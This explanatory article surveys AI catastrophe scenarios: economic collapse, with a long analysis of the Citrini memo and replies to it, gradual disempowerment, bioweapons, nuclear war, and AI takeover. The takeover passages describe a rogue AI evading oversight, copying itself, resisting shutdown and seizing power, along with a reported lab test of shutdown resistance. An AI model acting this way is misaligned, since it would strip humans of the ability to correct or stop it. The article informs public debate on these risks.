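# AI catastrophe scenarios in public debate, from economic collapse to genocidal robots

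## What counts as an AI catastrophe, and how the list of scenarios reached the public

An AI catastrophe is a disaster on a very large scale that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible. In the 2020s people applied the phrase to very different events, so two people arguing about "AI doom" may have had different scenarios in mind. In one, AI does office work so cheaply that millions of people lose their salaries, spending falls sharply and the stock market crashes. A memo by the firm Citrini Research spread that version among investors. In another, machines kill every human being, which would be permanent, whereas economies have recovered from crashes before. The scenarios also call for different remedies, such as unemployment benefits for the first and an emergency off switch for the second.

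### How a disaster can end

Catastrophe is the broadest term and means very large harm from which humanity may recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, would qualify. Surveys use different minimum levels of harm, so an estimate of the chance of catastrophe means little without its threshold.

Philosophers have a separate term, existential catastrophe. Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, follows Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the standard case. Ord's other examples are a collapse of civilization with no recovery and a dystopian dictatorship that never ends.

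An engineered disease could cause extinction if it reached every island and research station. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilization. For example, a nuclear war might leave scattered farming villages that never industrialize again because the easily mined coal and ore are gone. In permanent disempowerment, people live on, perhaps comfortably, but never regain any real influence over what happens. Everyone might receive an income from an economy run by AI systems, yet be unable to change anything by voting, striking or revolting. Ord's dictatorship would also permanently disempower nearly everyone, although a few humans would keep their power.

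A catastrophe is existential if humanity cannot recover from it, so the death toll can mislead. A war that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, but losing control of AI would be if nobody could reverse it, even without any deaths.

### How it starts and spreads

Accounts of how such a disaster begins use a few technical terms. An agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, using software tools or machines. An agent arranging a conference, for example, would find the rooms, write to the speakers and pay the deposits. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. This can happen without malice. A hospital agent told to shorten the waiting list might delete patients' names from it. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People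 can usually correct a misaligned system if they can outwit it, but they might be unable to correct a superintelligent one.

The scenarios can be compared by what starts the harm, how it spreads to everyone else, and how it ends. It can start with someone who wants to do harm, a company or government going about its business, or an AI system itself. The table briefly compares the scenarios that come up most often, as their proponents describe them.

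| Scenario | What starts it | How the harm spreads | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic collapse | Firms replace workers with AI | Lost wages cut spending; firms with falling sales cut more staff | Catastrophe |
| Gradual loss of influence | Companies and governments hand over decisions bit by bit | Institutions stop needing people | Permanent disempowerment |
| Engineered pandemic | A person or group uses AI to make a pathogen | Infection | Catastrophe, or extinction at the extreme |
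| Nuclear war | AI enters, or breaks into, military decision-making | Retaliation, then cold and famine | Catastrophe or irreversible collapse |
| Seizure of power | A ruler or company commands AI and loyal machines | Force and surveillance | Permanent disempowerment |
| AI takeover | A misaligned AI acts against human wishes | It copies itself, hacks, gathers resources and resists shutdown | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |

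Evidence for one column does not carry over to the next. A laboratory test in which an AI resists shutdown is evidence about how a takeover might start, but it doesn't show whether the system could take control of a power station, let alone reach eight billion people.

### From one sentence to a catalogue, 2023 to January 2026

Specialists drew up catastrophe scenarios well before the public heard of them, and some academic lists run to several dozen. In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an essay on how rogue AI systems might arise. The scenarios in Bengio (2023) range from people with genocidal intentions deliberately building or releasing such a system to an unintended catastrophe caused by misalignment.

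In a one-sentence statement that newspapers reported that month, hundreds of researchers and executives asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Michigan Public, 2025). They did not explain how AI could cause extinction. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Oman Observer, criticized the warnings as "notably light on details" and added that some AI systems of the day could barely add and subtract. The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* tried to supply the missing details with three scenarios.

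Safety researchers sorted the dangers by cause. An influential scheme from 2023 has four headings. "Malicious use" covers people who set out to do harm with AI. "AI race" covers competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. "Organizational risks" are accidents that arise from human error and the complexity of the systems involved. "Rogue AIs" are agents far more intelligent than humans that humans struggle to control. Any of these causes could in principle lead to anything from a brief disruption to extinction. The scheme has no separate heading for unemployment.

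In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a list for general readers, on its website. It begins with bioweapons and cautions that it covers only a few risks where the danger was already visible, not every risk or necessarily the most likely ones. The same caution applies to most of the lists that followed, because writers choose scenarios that readers will understand, and these aren't necessarily the most probable. By September 2025 the debate had a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Michigan Public reported that its co-author Nate Soares was telling interviewers that time was running out.

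Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the fullest catalogue of catastrophe scenarios from inside the industry in an essay on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the remedies more worth reading than the warnings, but the warnings made the news. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose writers had an advance copy, presented the essay as an alarm about civilization-level damage.

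Amodei begins *The Adolescence of Technology* by defining the level of AI that worries him, which he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but could direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies at once, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he thought it might be one to two years away, or considerably further. He also noted that AI had struggled with elementary-school arithmetic three years earlier and was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

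He then asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. They might have hostile aims of their own and the means to dominate everyone else, which he calls autonomy risks. They might follow instructions like mercenaries, in which case terrorists could hire them to cause destruction. A dictator or rogue company that owned them might use them to seize power. Even if they threatened nobody and traded peacefully, they might cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth. His last concern is indirect effects, the destabilizing changes that a flood of new technology could bring.

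Amodei orders the risks so that each one assumes a little more good behavior, first by the machines and then by the people who control them. If the AI is obedient and those people are decent, the first three dangers disappear but the economic one remains. This order is more useful for comparing scenarios than a list of weapons, because it separates disasters that require AI to misbehave from those that require only that it work. However, the headings don't establish how bad each outcome would be. Amodei includes mass unemployment among the "severe risks" but doesn't say how its severity compares with that of extinction.

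Amodei does not intend anything in his catalogue to convey certainty "or even likelihood". He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. He also doesn't commit to any one scenario for the risks from AI autonomy. An AI might pick up the idea of rebellion from the science fiction in its training data, carry a moral principle to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is inside a video game whose object is to defeat the other players. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," he writes, because he thinks the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is dangerous enough. That is a reasonable position for someone deciding how much to spend on safety research, but it gives an outsider very little to check.

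### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

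There had been similar resignations before, but this time a colleague who was staying publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three of the company's researchers who went public that night. Many observers saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or as marketing ahead of a stock listing, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that some of the best-known people in AI had expressed similar fears for years.

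Like the 2023 statement, the posts that made the news named extinction as the endpoint without explaining how it would happen. They mentioned only the start, a race between companies toward AI that improves itself. Later in the month, Coxon admitted on X that he had to get better at explaining the route to extinction, and that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

News organizations supplied the scenarios instead. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* came out the same week and describes two paths, one in which humans turn very powerful AI into a weapon and one in which they lose control of it. On the first path, AI makes it easier for bad actors to create biological, chemical or other weapons. On the second, a rogue system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. It might then cripple infrastructure with a huge cyberattack, develop weapons for others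 to use, or centralize power in a way that brings down civilization. The explainer lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, as another feared pathway. This might leave people too little time to notice the other dangers, though it is not a harm in itself.

Axios also reported that "doom" has no agreed meaning. Some people who quote a p(doom), their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

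The Associated Press explainer, by Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan, went out on September 23. It ran under several headlines, among them ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). The reporters take the scenarios one at a time:

- **Nuclear winter.** AI leads countries to fire nuclear missiles at each other, and the aftermath devastates life on Earth. The reporters attribute the winter to radioactive fallout, though the mechanism that climate scientists describe is soot from burning cities, which blocks sunlight. They cite a 2025 report from the research organization RAND, which found that safeguards in command systems ruled this out "at present" but that the position could change if militaries build AI into their decisions.
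- **Bioweapons.** Attackers make a new pathogen in a laboratory and release it in several places at once. In RAND's version humans oversee and carry out the attack.
- **Runaway AI.** A misaligned system removes people because they are in its way. The example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's old thought experiment about an advanced AI with orders to make as many paper clips as possible, which ends by turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories.
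- **A takeover of the internet.** Amodei had warned that month that a swarm of agents might within months be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of computers under the control of malicious software.

The last two items show how widely the word "catastrophe" is applied. The paper clip story ends in human extinction. Claims Journal puts the possible damage from the botnet at billions of dollars, and single hurricanes have cost more than a hundred billion. An attack that also shut down electricity and water for months would be far worse, but the case for that possibility has to be made separately. Sources also use technical terms differently. The AP reporters treat superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the same thing, whereas Axios calls AGI the forerunner of superintelligence. A reader of both could easily misjudge how near either is supposed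 to be.

The Axios list gives less attention than Amodei's five headings to people using AI to gain power. It includes a rogue AI concentrating power, but not the dictator or company of Amodei's third heading, or robots that kill on a government's orders. It also omits a gradual loss of human influence. Axios mentions loss of control over society as one meaning of "doom", but every route it describes involves an AI escaping human control.

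Axios also leaves out economic collapse, probably because its headline limits the article to ways AI could kill us all. Other writers did include economic disaster. Amodei gave the economy a heading in January. A columnist in The Spectator discussed war and engineered viruses, then predicted the failure of an industry, which the columnist considered much likelier and which could be the first sign of "a wider economic apocalypse". The public was already familiar with economic concerns. According to a September column, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), much of the backlash against AI until Coxon resigned had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers.

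## Economic collapse: AI succeeds and the consumer economy fails

In this scenario, AI works as its makers hope and companies become more productive, but the economy fails because too few people still earn the money to buy what it produces. Investors know the story from Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which circulated under the headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It came out on February 22, 2026, and is written as an investor memo dated June 30, 2028, looking back on two years of decline. Alap Shah, a co-author from outside the firm, supplied the idea. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, calls Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, the top finance writer on the newsletter site Substack. The writers call their story "a scenario, not a prediction" and are certain that parts of it won't happen.

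### From office layoffs to a mortgage scare

The story begins in late 2025, when coding agents become good enough to copy the main functions of ordinary business software in a few weeks. A company facing a $500,000 renewal can threaten to build its own version, and one purchasing manager in the memo gets 30% off that way. Software suppliers also lose money because many charge per user, so a client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licenses. In the story, the real company ServiceNow cuts 15% of its own workforce in October 2026 and spends the savings on more AI.

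Other employers of office workers then make the same calculation. Citrini's example is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI bill has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. A recession doesn't stop AI spending in the story because companies buy AI to save money, and falling sales make saving more urgent.

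Meanwhile, AI agents start doing people's shopping. They compare every price, cancel forgotten subscriptions and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. Delivery apps, insurers, travel sites and card companies lose the income they earned from customers too busy to shop around. Estate agents' commissions for representing buyers drop from 2.5–3% to under 1%.

The damage spreads because office workers spend so much. They hold half of US jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, by Citrini's figures. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. Thousands of others do the same, which pushes down pay for existing drivers. High earners live on savings for two or three quarters, so the trouble appears late in official figures. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

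Citrini's memo estimates that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. By the memo's own spending shares, the total would fall by only 1.5% even if 2% of white-collar workers stopped all discretionary spending. To reach 3–4%, the job losses must be mainly among the best paid, or people who still have jobs must cut back out of fear, and the memo assumes both.

Debt then turns the recession into a financial crisis. Investment funds in the private credit market have lent heavily to software companies, assuming customers would keep renewing. In September 2027 the customer-service software firm Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Much of the money behind such loans belongs to life insurers, who owe it to ordinary savers as annuities. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital, but the insurers can't raise it on decent terms, and markets crash in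 November.

By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Home prices are down 11% in San Francisco. The $13 trillion mortgage market has not failed yet, and missed payments are still well below their 2008 level. But lenders no longer believe that borrowers with excellent credit records will keep their salaries for thirty years. If mortgages do fail, Citrini expects the fall in shares to rival the 57% drop of the 2008 financial crisis.

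### How the market reacted

The memo appeared on a Sunday. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow 1.7%, or about 800 points. American Express, one of the companies harmed in the memo's scenario, fell 7.2%. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* attributed that drop to research on AI job losses.

The memo got more blame for the sell-off than it deserved. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, listed IBM's 13% fall, its worst day since 2000, among the consequences, but the memo never mentions IBM, and Trading Economics linked the fall to new coding tools from Anthropic. President Trump had also just raised tariffs. KKR, a big private-credit manager, lost more than 8%, but *Stock Market Update*, a market bulletin, noted that such firms had been under pressure since the previous week, when news broke that a rival, Blue Owl, was restricting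 withdrawals. For weeks, investors had been selling stocks of companies that AI seemed likely to hurt. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on February 12, ten days before the memo. The index fell less than that on the Monday after the memo.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already on edge. He pointed out that the memo contained no new facts, so the reaction mainly showed how nervous investors were.

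### Ghost GDP

Citrini describes the boom before the crash as "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. The memo imagines a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. As an illustration, suppose each worker earned $150,000 a year. If clients still pay the same for the work, GDP stays the same, but $1.5 billion a year that used to reach Manhattan's landlords and restaurants now goes to the cluster's owners and their suppliers.

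That money still belongs to someone. If the owners spend it, or lend it to someone who does, total demand holds up and only the pattern of buying changes, with fewer restaurant meals and more data centers. If the money isn't spent, goods go unsold, firms cut production and GDP falls too. In both cases, ghost GDP in the strict sense can't last long.

However, an economy can grow for decades without wages rising. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested a similar pause as a milder version of the memo's future.

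Some current figures seem to show something similar. *GAGI* (2026) proposes an index that adjusts GDP per person for inequality. Ordinary GDP per person exceeded the adjusted index in every G7 country from 2010 to 2026, and the gap widened after 2022 as AI investment accelerated. This suggests that people have shared the growth unequally, but the gap existed long before AI agents, and it isn't evidence that money has stopped circulating.

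### When a spiral has no brake

The memo's central mechanism is the displacement spiral, in which layoffs cut spending and firms respond with more automation and more layoffs. Citrini says the spiral has "no natural brake". Whether it keeps growing or dies out depends on two quantities that Citrini does not estimate: the amount *a* by which firms cut payroll for each dollar of spending they lose, and the amount *b* by which households cut spending for each dollar of pay they lose.

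The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI layoffs first reduce yearly spending by $100 billion, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8. Firms respond to the lost sales by cutting payroll by $50 billion, and the people affected spend $40 billion less. That leads to another $20 billion of payroll cuts and $16 billion of lost spending. Each round is 40% as large as the one before, because *ab* = 0.4. The total fall in yearly spending is the first fall divided by (1 − *ab*), or about $167 billion.

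| *a* (payroll cut per $1 of lost sales) | *b* (spending cut per $1 of lost pay) | *ab* | Total fall, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | no limit |

The spiral has no brake only when *ab* reaches 1, because each round is then at least as large as the last. In an ordinary recession, *ab* is well below 1. Wages make up a little over half of US output (56% in 2024, according to the memo), so if firms cut pay in proportion to sales, *a* is about 0.5. Savings and unemployment benefits keep *b* below 1.

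The strongest argument for the memo is that AI raises *a*. A firm that loses a dollar of sales might normally let go of a few temporary workers. If software can replace whole departments, the firm might cut $1.25 of pay for the same lost dollar. Fear could raise *b* as well, if people who still have jobs stop spending in case they are next. Neither could go on forever, since a firm can't cut staff it no longer has, but the fall could be very deep before it stopped.

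### Why firms might not stop themselves

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the memo and tries to explain, with a formal model, why firms would all continue layoffs even if every manager can see that they destroy customers. In the model, the firm that automates a job keeps all of the savings, while the loss of a customer falls on every firm in the market.

An example with round numbers shows how their equations work. Ten identical firms sell in one market. A worker costs $100 and AI can do the same job for $80, so replacing the worker saves $20. The worker spends half of all income in this market, and that income falls from $100 to $30 from other sources, so sales across the market fall by $35, or $3.50 per firm. The firm that replaced the worker is $16.50 better off, but the ten firms together are $15 worse off. Each firm gains by automating regardless of what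 the others do, so they all automate and end up with lower profits than if none had. An agreement not to automate wouldn't last, because each firm would profit from breaking it.

In general, a firm automates the share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its work when fitting AI into the business costs more with each extra task. *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the market's lost sales per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* the difficulty of fitting the AI in. The share that would maximize the firms' joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between the two shares widens with more competitors and is zero for a monopolist. If AI costs $30 instead of $80, some automation is good for all ten firms, but they automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their joint profit.

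This is the most rigorous support the memo has, though it falls short of the memo's conclusion. Firms in the model automate too much, but they choose only once, so there is no repeating spiral. The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas drop that assumption, the problem shrinks, and in the $30 case it disappears if owners spend half of their savings in the market. They think a model with many sectors would look worse, since people who lose their jobs buy less of everything. But the owners' money would also reach other sectors, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too slowly. The researchers consider this unlikely, because workers in past waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of income. They present their finding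 as a structural weakness in the economy, not as a diagnosis of a crisis already under way.

### The replies from Citadel Securities and Paul Krugman

Two days after the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a detailed reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the strategist Frank Flight. The reply and Krugman's essay both dispute the first step of the arithmetic, the initial fall in spending, without which the spiral can't start.

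The wages that companies save by using AI become someone else's income. Owners can reinvest their profits, pay them out or spend them, and the government can tax them. Citadel Securities concedes that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend some of it. The firm also argues that output can't keep rising while all demand collapses, because in national accounting total output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports.

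Citrini's timeline partly avoids that objection. AI investment fills the gap at first, and then real GDP falls for two quarters in 2027, so output and demand shrink together. But the narrator of 2028 insists that "the output is still there" and never explains who is buying it. The memo also has the big cloud companies spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers during the slump, which is a great deal of demand. The best defense of the scenario is that some of this money leaves the country, since Taiwan and South Korea make the chips and do very well in the story. That could help explain a slump in the United States, but not a worldwide one.

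Krugman relies more on prices. If AI makes things cheaper, people who still have their jobs can afford more, and their extra spending makes up for the cuts by people who have lost theirs. The memo is weak on this point because it counts every commission and card fee that AI agents eliminate as lost revenue but leaves out the money customers save. If the commission on a $500,000 house falls from 3% to 1%, the buyer and seller together have another $10,000 to spend.

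Krugman allows that AI could cause a recession in one case, if the people and firms it hurts are so deep in debt that they have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence that they are. The memo's second half is about this case, but Krugman doesn't discuss it and takes the memo to be mainly about middlemen such as delivery apps. A mortgage payment stays the same when wages and prices fall, so lower prices don't help much with it, and the bank can't collect it from the people who got richer. Debt is therefore the memo's best answer on both income and prices, and the memo's argument depends heavily on how much the likely losers owe and to whom.

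Another dispute is over how quickly AI will spread. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Citadel Securities pointed to surveys in which daily use of AI at work was "unexpectedly stable", and to job advertisements for software engineers, which had risen 11% in a year. The firm also expects computing costs to slow adoption. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more chips and electricity, which would raise the price of both, and at some point employing people would be cheaper.

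A slower pace matters because workers would have time to retrain or retire, and no single year would see a large initial fall. Citrini replies that the companies in most danger adopt AI fastest, because they can't risk waiting, and fund it by cutting salaries. The memo also assumes that an agent costing $200 a month can replace the $180,000-a-year product manager. If that were true, the agent's price could rise 75-fold before the human became cheaper, so rising computing costs would slow replacement only at a late stage. The memo offers no evidence for this assumption. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

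The historical record on new jobs supports the critics. Farming fell from 30–40% of US jobs to 2–5%, and the workers found other work. Krugman can't think of a case in which a technology that wiped out an industry also caused an economic crisis. The 1990s technology boom led to a recession only when it ended. Citrini replies that every new job in the past needed a human, whereas AI keeps getting better at the work that displaced people would move to. This is the memo's strongest argument against relying on history, though it applies mainly to work done at a computer. Citadel Securities stresses that many jobs are physical or depend on trust or legal responsibility.

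People might also keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, which would make automation less attractive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this only delays the problem. For wages alone to stop automation, they would have to fall almost to the price of the AI, and workers on such wages would buy very little.

Finally, governments and central banks would respond. Citadel Securities expects democracies under this much strain to change their tax, spending and regulatory policies. In the memo, Congress argues about payments to displaced workers while tax revenue runs 12% below projections, because most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's work. Citrini thinks rate cuts don't help because cheap credit can't make human intelligence scarce again.

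This answer confuses jobs with spending. A central bank can't give a product manager the old job back, but a government check to the manager reduces *b* and slows the spiral even if nobody is rehired. Citrini concedes that the United States can't run out of its own currency and that it ran deficits of about 15% of GDP during the pandemic. If AI were producing plenty of cheap goods, the government could hand out money with less risk of inflation than usual. The remaining obstacle is political delay, a serious danger to people who miss mortgage payments in the meantime. Payments wouldn't stop automation, however. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a universal basic income raises living standards but doesn't change any firm's incentive to automate, and only a tax on each automated task removes the excess automation.

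Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require AI to replace nearly all human labor, with no response from government and almost nowhere to invest the profits. But the memo's 10.2% unemployment rate doesn't require near-total automation, since unemployment briefly came close to 15% in April 2020 without machines taking over office work. The firm's argument is stronger against the claim that the decline would never stop by itself.

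### The opposite crash

People who warn of an "AI crash" often mean an investment bust, in which AI companies earn less than investors expected, share prices fall, data center projects stop and lenders lose their money. Companies like the chipmaker Nvidia would be among the first to suffer. In Citrini's story, by contrast, AI suppliers thrive while their customers' customers go broke, and Nvidia is still reporting record revenue as the economy sinks.

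Some critics think the second kind of crash rules out the first. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that automation destroys jobs by making each worker more productive, that AI has not made workers more productive, and that fears of mass job losses are therefore speculative. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm expects that AI companies will never make a profit and that the boom will end in a bust. The logic of the first argument is sound, but both writers rely on a low estimate of what AI systems can do, and parts of that estimate are out of date after progress during 2026.

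AI could be useful and still cause a bust if investors misjudge who will profit from it. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) cites the railroads, which transformed the American economy but still ruined their investors in the Panic of 1873. If several companies sell similar models, competition may push prices so low that none of them recovers its costs, however much their customers benefit. The amount of borrowing largely determines how far the harm spreads. The dot-com boom relied less on debt than the housing boom did, so its bust led to a fairly mild recession, while the housing bust of 2008 set off a financial crisis. Lichtenberg's *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported that by November 2026 forecasters at Capital Economics thought the AI stock boom was in its final stages.

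One crash could also lead to the other. NPR cites a study by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu of jobs that were vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. Between 1990 and 2017, 88% of the decline in these jobs' share of employment happened during recessions or in the months just before and after them. Firms seem to put off replacing people until a downturn forces them to cut costs. The price war that ruined AI investors would also make AI cheaper for other employers, who could then use it to replace workers. But firms short of cash might have less to spend on AI.

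### From depression to existential catastrophe

Citrini doesn't describe the end of civilization. Near its end, the memo says that "repricing is not the same as collapse" and that the economy can find a new balance. Its worst case for share prices matches the fall of 2007–2009, from which the market recovered. The US economy also recovered from the Great Depression, when unemployment reached about 25%. A global depression on that scale would be a catastrophe and could ruin hundreds of millions of lives, but it would not be existential unless something else happened too.

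Economic collapse might lead to war. The Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, and a similar slump today could put reckless leaders in charge of nuclear weapons. But the case for extinction or irreversible collapse would then depend on how destructive such a war could be.

Production might also break down, although a fall in spending would leave farms, power stations and water systems intact, and in this scenario AI has made many of them more productive. People without money could still go hungry while warehouses were full of food, as some did in the 1930s. Hunger would destroy civilization only if governments in nearly every country failed to distribute food for years and hungry people neither replaced those governments nor seized the food.

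The third possibility is that the depression ends but most people never regain their place in the economy. After earlier slumps, employers needed workers again, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. If AI permanently removed those needs, output and share prices could recover fully while most of humanity lived on whatever the owners of the machines chose to give them.

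## Gradual loss of human influence

In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and government until they have little influence left, although no AI ever seizes power. Output may rise every year while this happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could end up permanently disempowered, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

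### What institutions need from people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People deliberately control them, for example by choosing what to buy and whom to elect. These systems also depend on people. A factory owner has to pay workers enough to turn up, and a government has to keep its taxpayers, soldiers and clerks reasonably content. Nobody designed the protection this dependence gives people, and it is easy to overlook because no large society has ever been without it.

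Most people influence the economy by spending their wages, because firms make what wage earners will buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms will make what the machines' owners buy instead. This can happen even if people get richer. Suppose households account for 70% of spending in an economy. If total spending grows tenfold and household spending only doubles, the household share falls to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford the land, energy and food they need.

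Culture, meaning the beliefs, customs and art that people pass on, has so far spread only through human minds. Ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them, as a ban on eating would. If AI systems write most books and songs and act as people's friends and advisers, ideas can spread without doing any human good. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is otherwise critical, accepts this point. Cultures have had to keep people alive and productive, but that limit disappears once human labor is obsolete.

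States need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and run the administration. A government that loses its citizens' consent risks tax strikes, mutinies and officials who are slow to carry out orders. It can ignore those risks if it taxes AI companies, polices with machines and uses software to draft and apply its laws. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to work out which laws to pass and even what the law is. They might come to see human decisions as "an inefficiency or security risk".

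When the economy, government or culture fails, people usually repair it by using one of the other two. Voters demanded clean-water laws when factories poisoned rivers, and newspapers exposed governments that lied. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three systems at once, so that each loss makes the next more likely. Companies with few employees and large profits can lobby against limits on automation. Looser laws bring more automation, and AI-written media can make this seem natural, so fewer people vote against it.

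*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests how people might begin to lose influence while they still have jobs. Some users rely on a chatbot so much that their beliefs or actions stop reflecting their own values. If these users, working with AI, outcompete people who work without it, more and more important work will reflect values that unaided people would not have chosen. The link between individual users and society is still hypothetical, and the researchers treat the society-wide loss as more permanent and pervasive than any single user's loss.

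### Why obedient AI would not prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning every AI system with its owner would not be enough, because much of the danger comes from what owners want and from competition between them.

Suppose ten newspapers in a city each have an obedient AI that could replace their reporters. Every editor would prefer a city with human reporters, but a paper that keeps them has higher costs and may go out of business. Each AI honestly advises its editor to automate before the others do. The city ends up with a press that none of the editors wanted, even though no AI disobeyed anyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the same trap in their model of layoffs, where the harm is that firms lose customers rather than that a city loses people who could question its government.

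Bales describes a further problem with the goals owners give AI. AI may work best with an easily measured target such as GDP, but a system that pursues only GDP might choose an industrial policy so polluting that people end up worse off. A minor version of this problem already exists in academia, where a researcher can collect citations by publishing a paper full of errors, because others will cite it to correct it.

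An AI that serves an organization doesn't necessarily serve the people who run it. In an exchange with Davidson, Kulveit argued that if the US government's AI systems were loyal to the state as an institution, officials would end up rubber-stamping their decisions. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. Citizens would have little influence in either case. A loyal AI assistant for every citizen would help, but a corporation in a dispute with a citizen could buy far more computing power for its side.

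*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is more hopeful and asks how people can keep control of the things they care about even if they don't control the AI, much as a patient who can't supervise a surgeon's hands can still refuse the operation. The paper also cites three kinds of disempowerment that Bales described in 2024. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), stop them from getting what they want (incapacitation), or take the leading role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). People could be disenfranchised while living comfortably and noticing no loss from day to day.

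### The comparison with oil states

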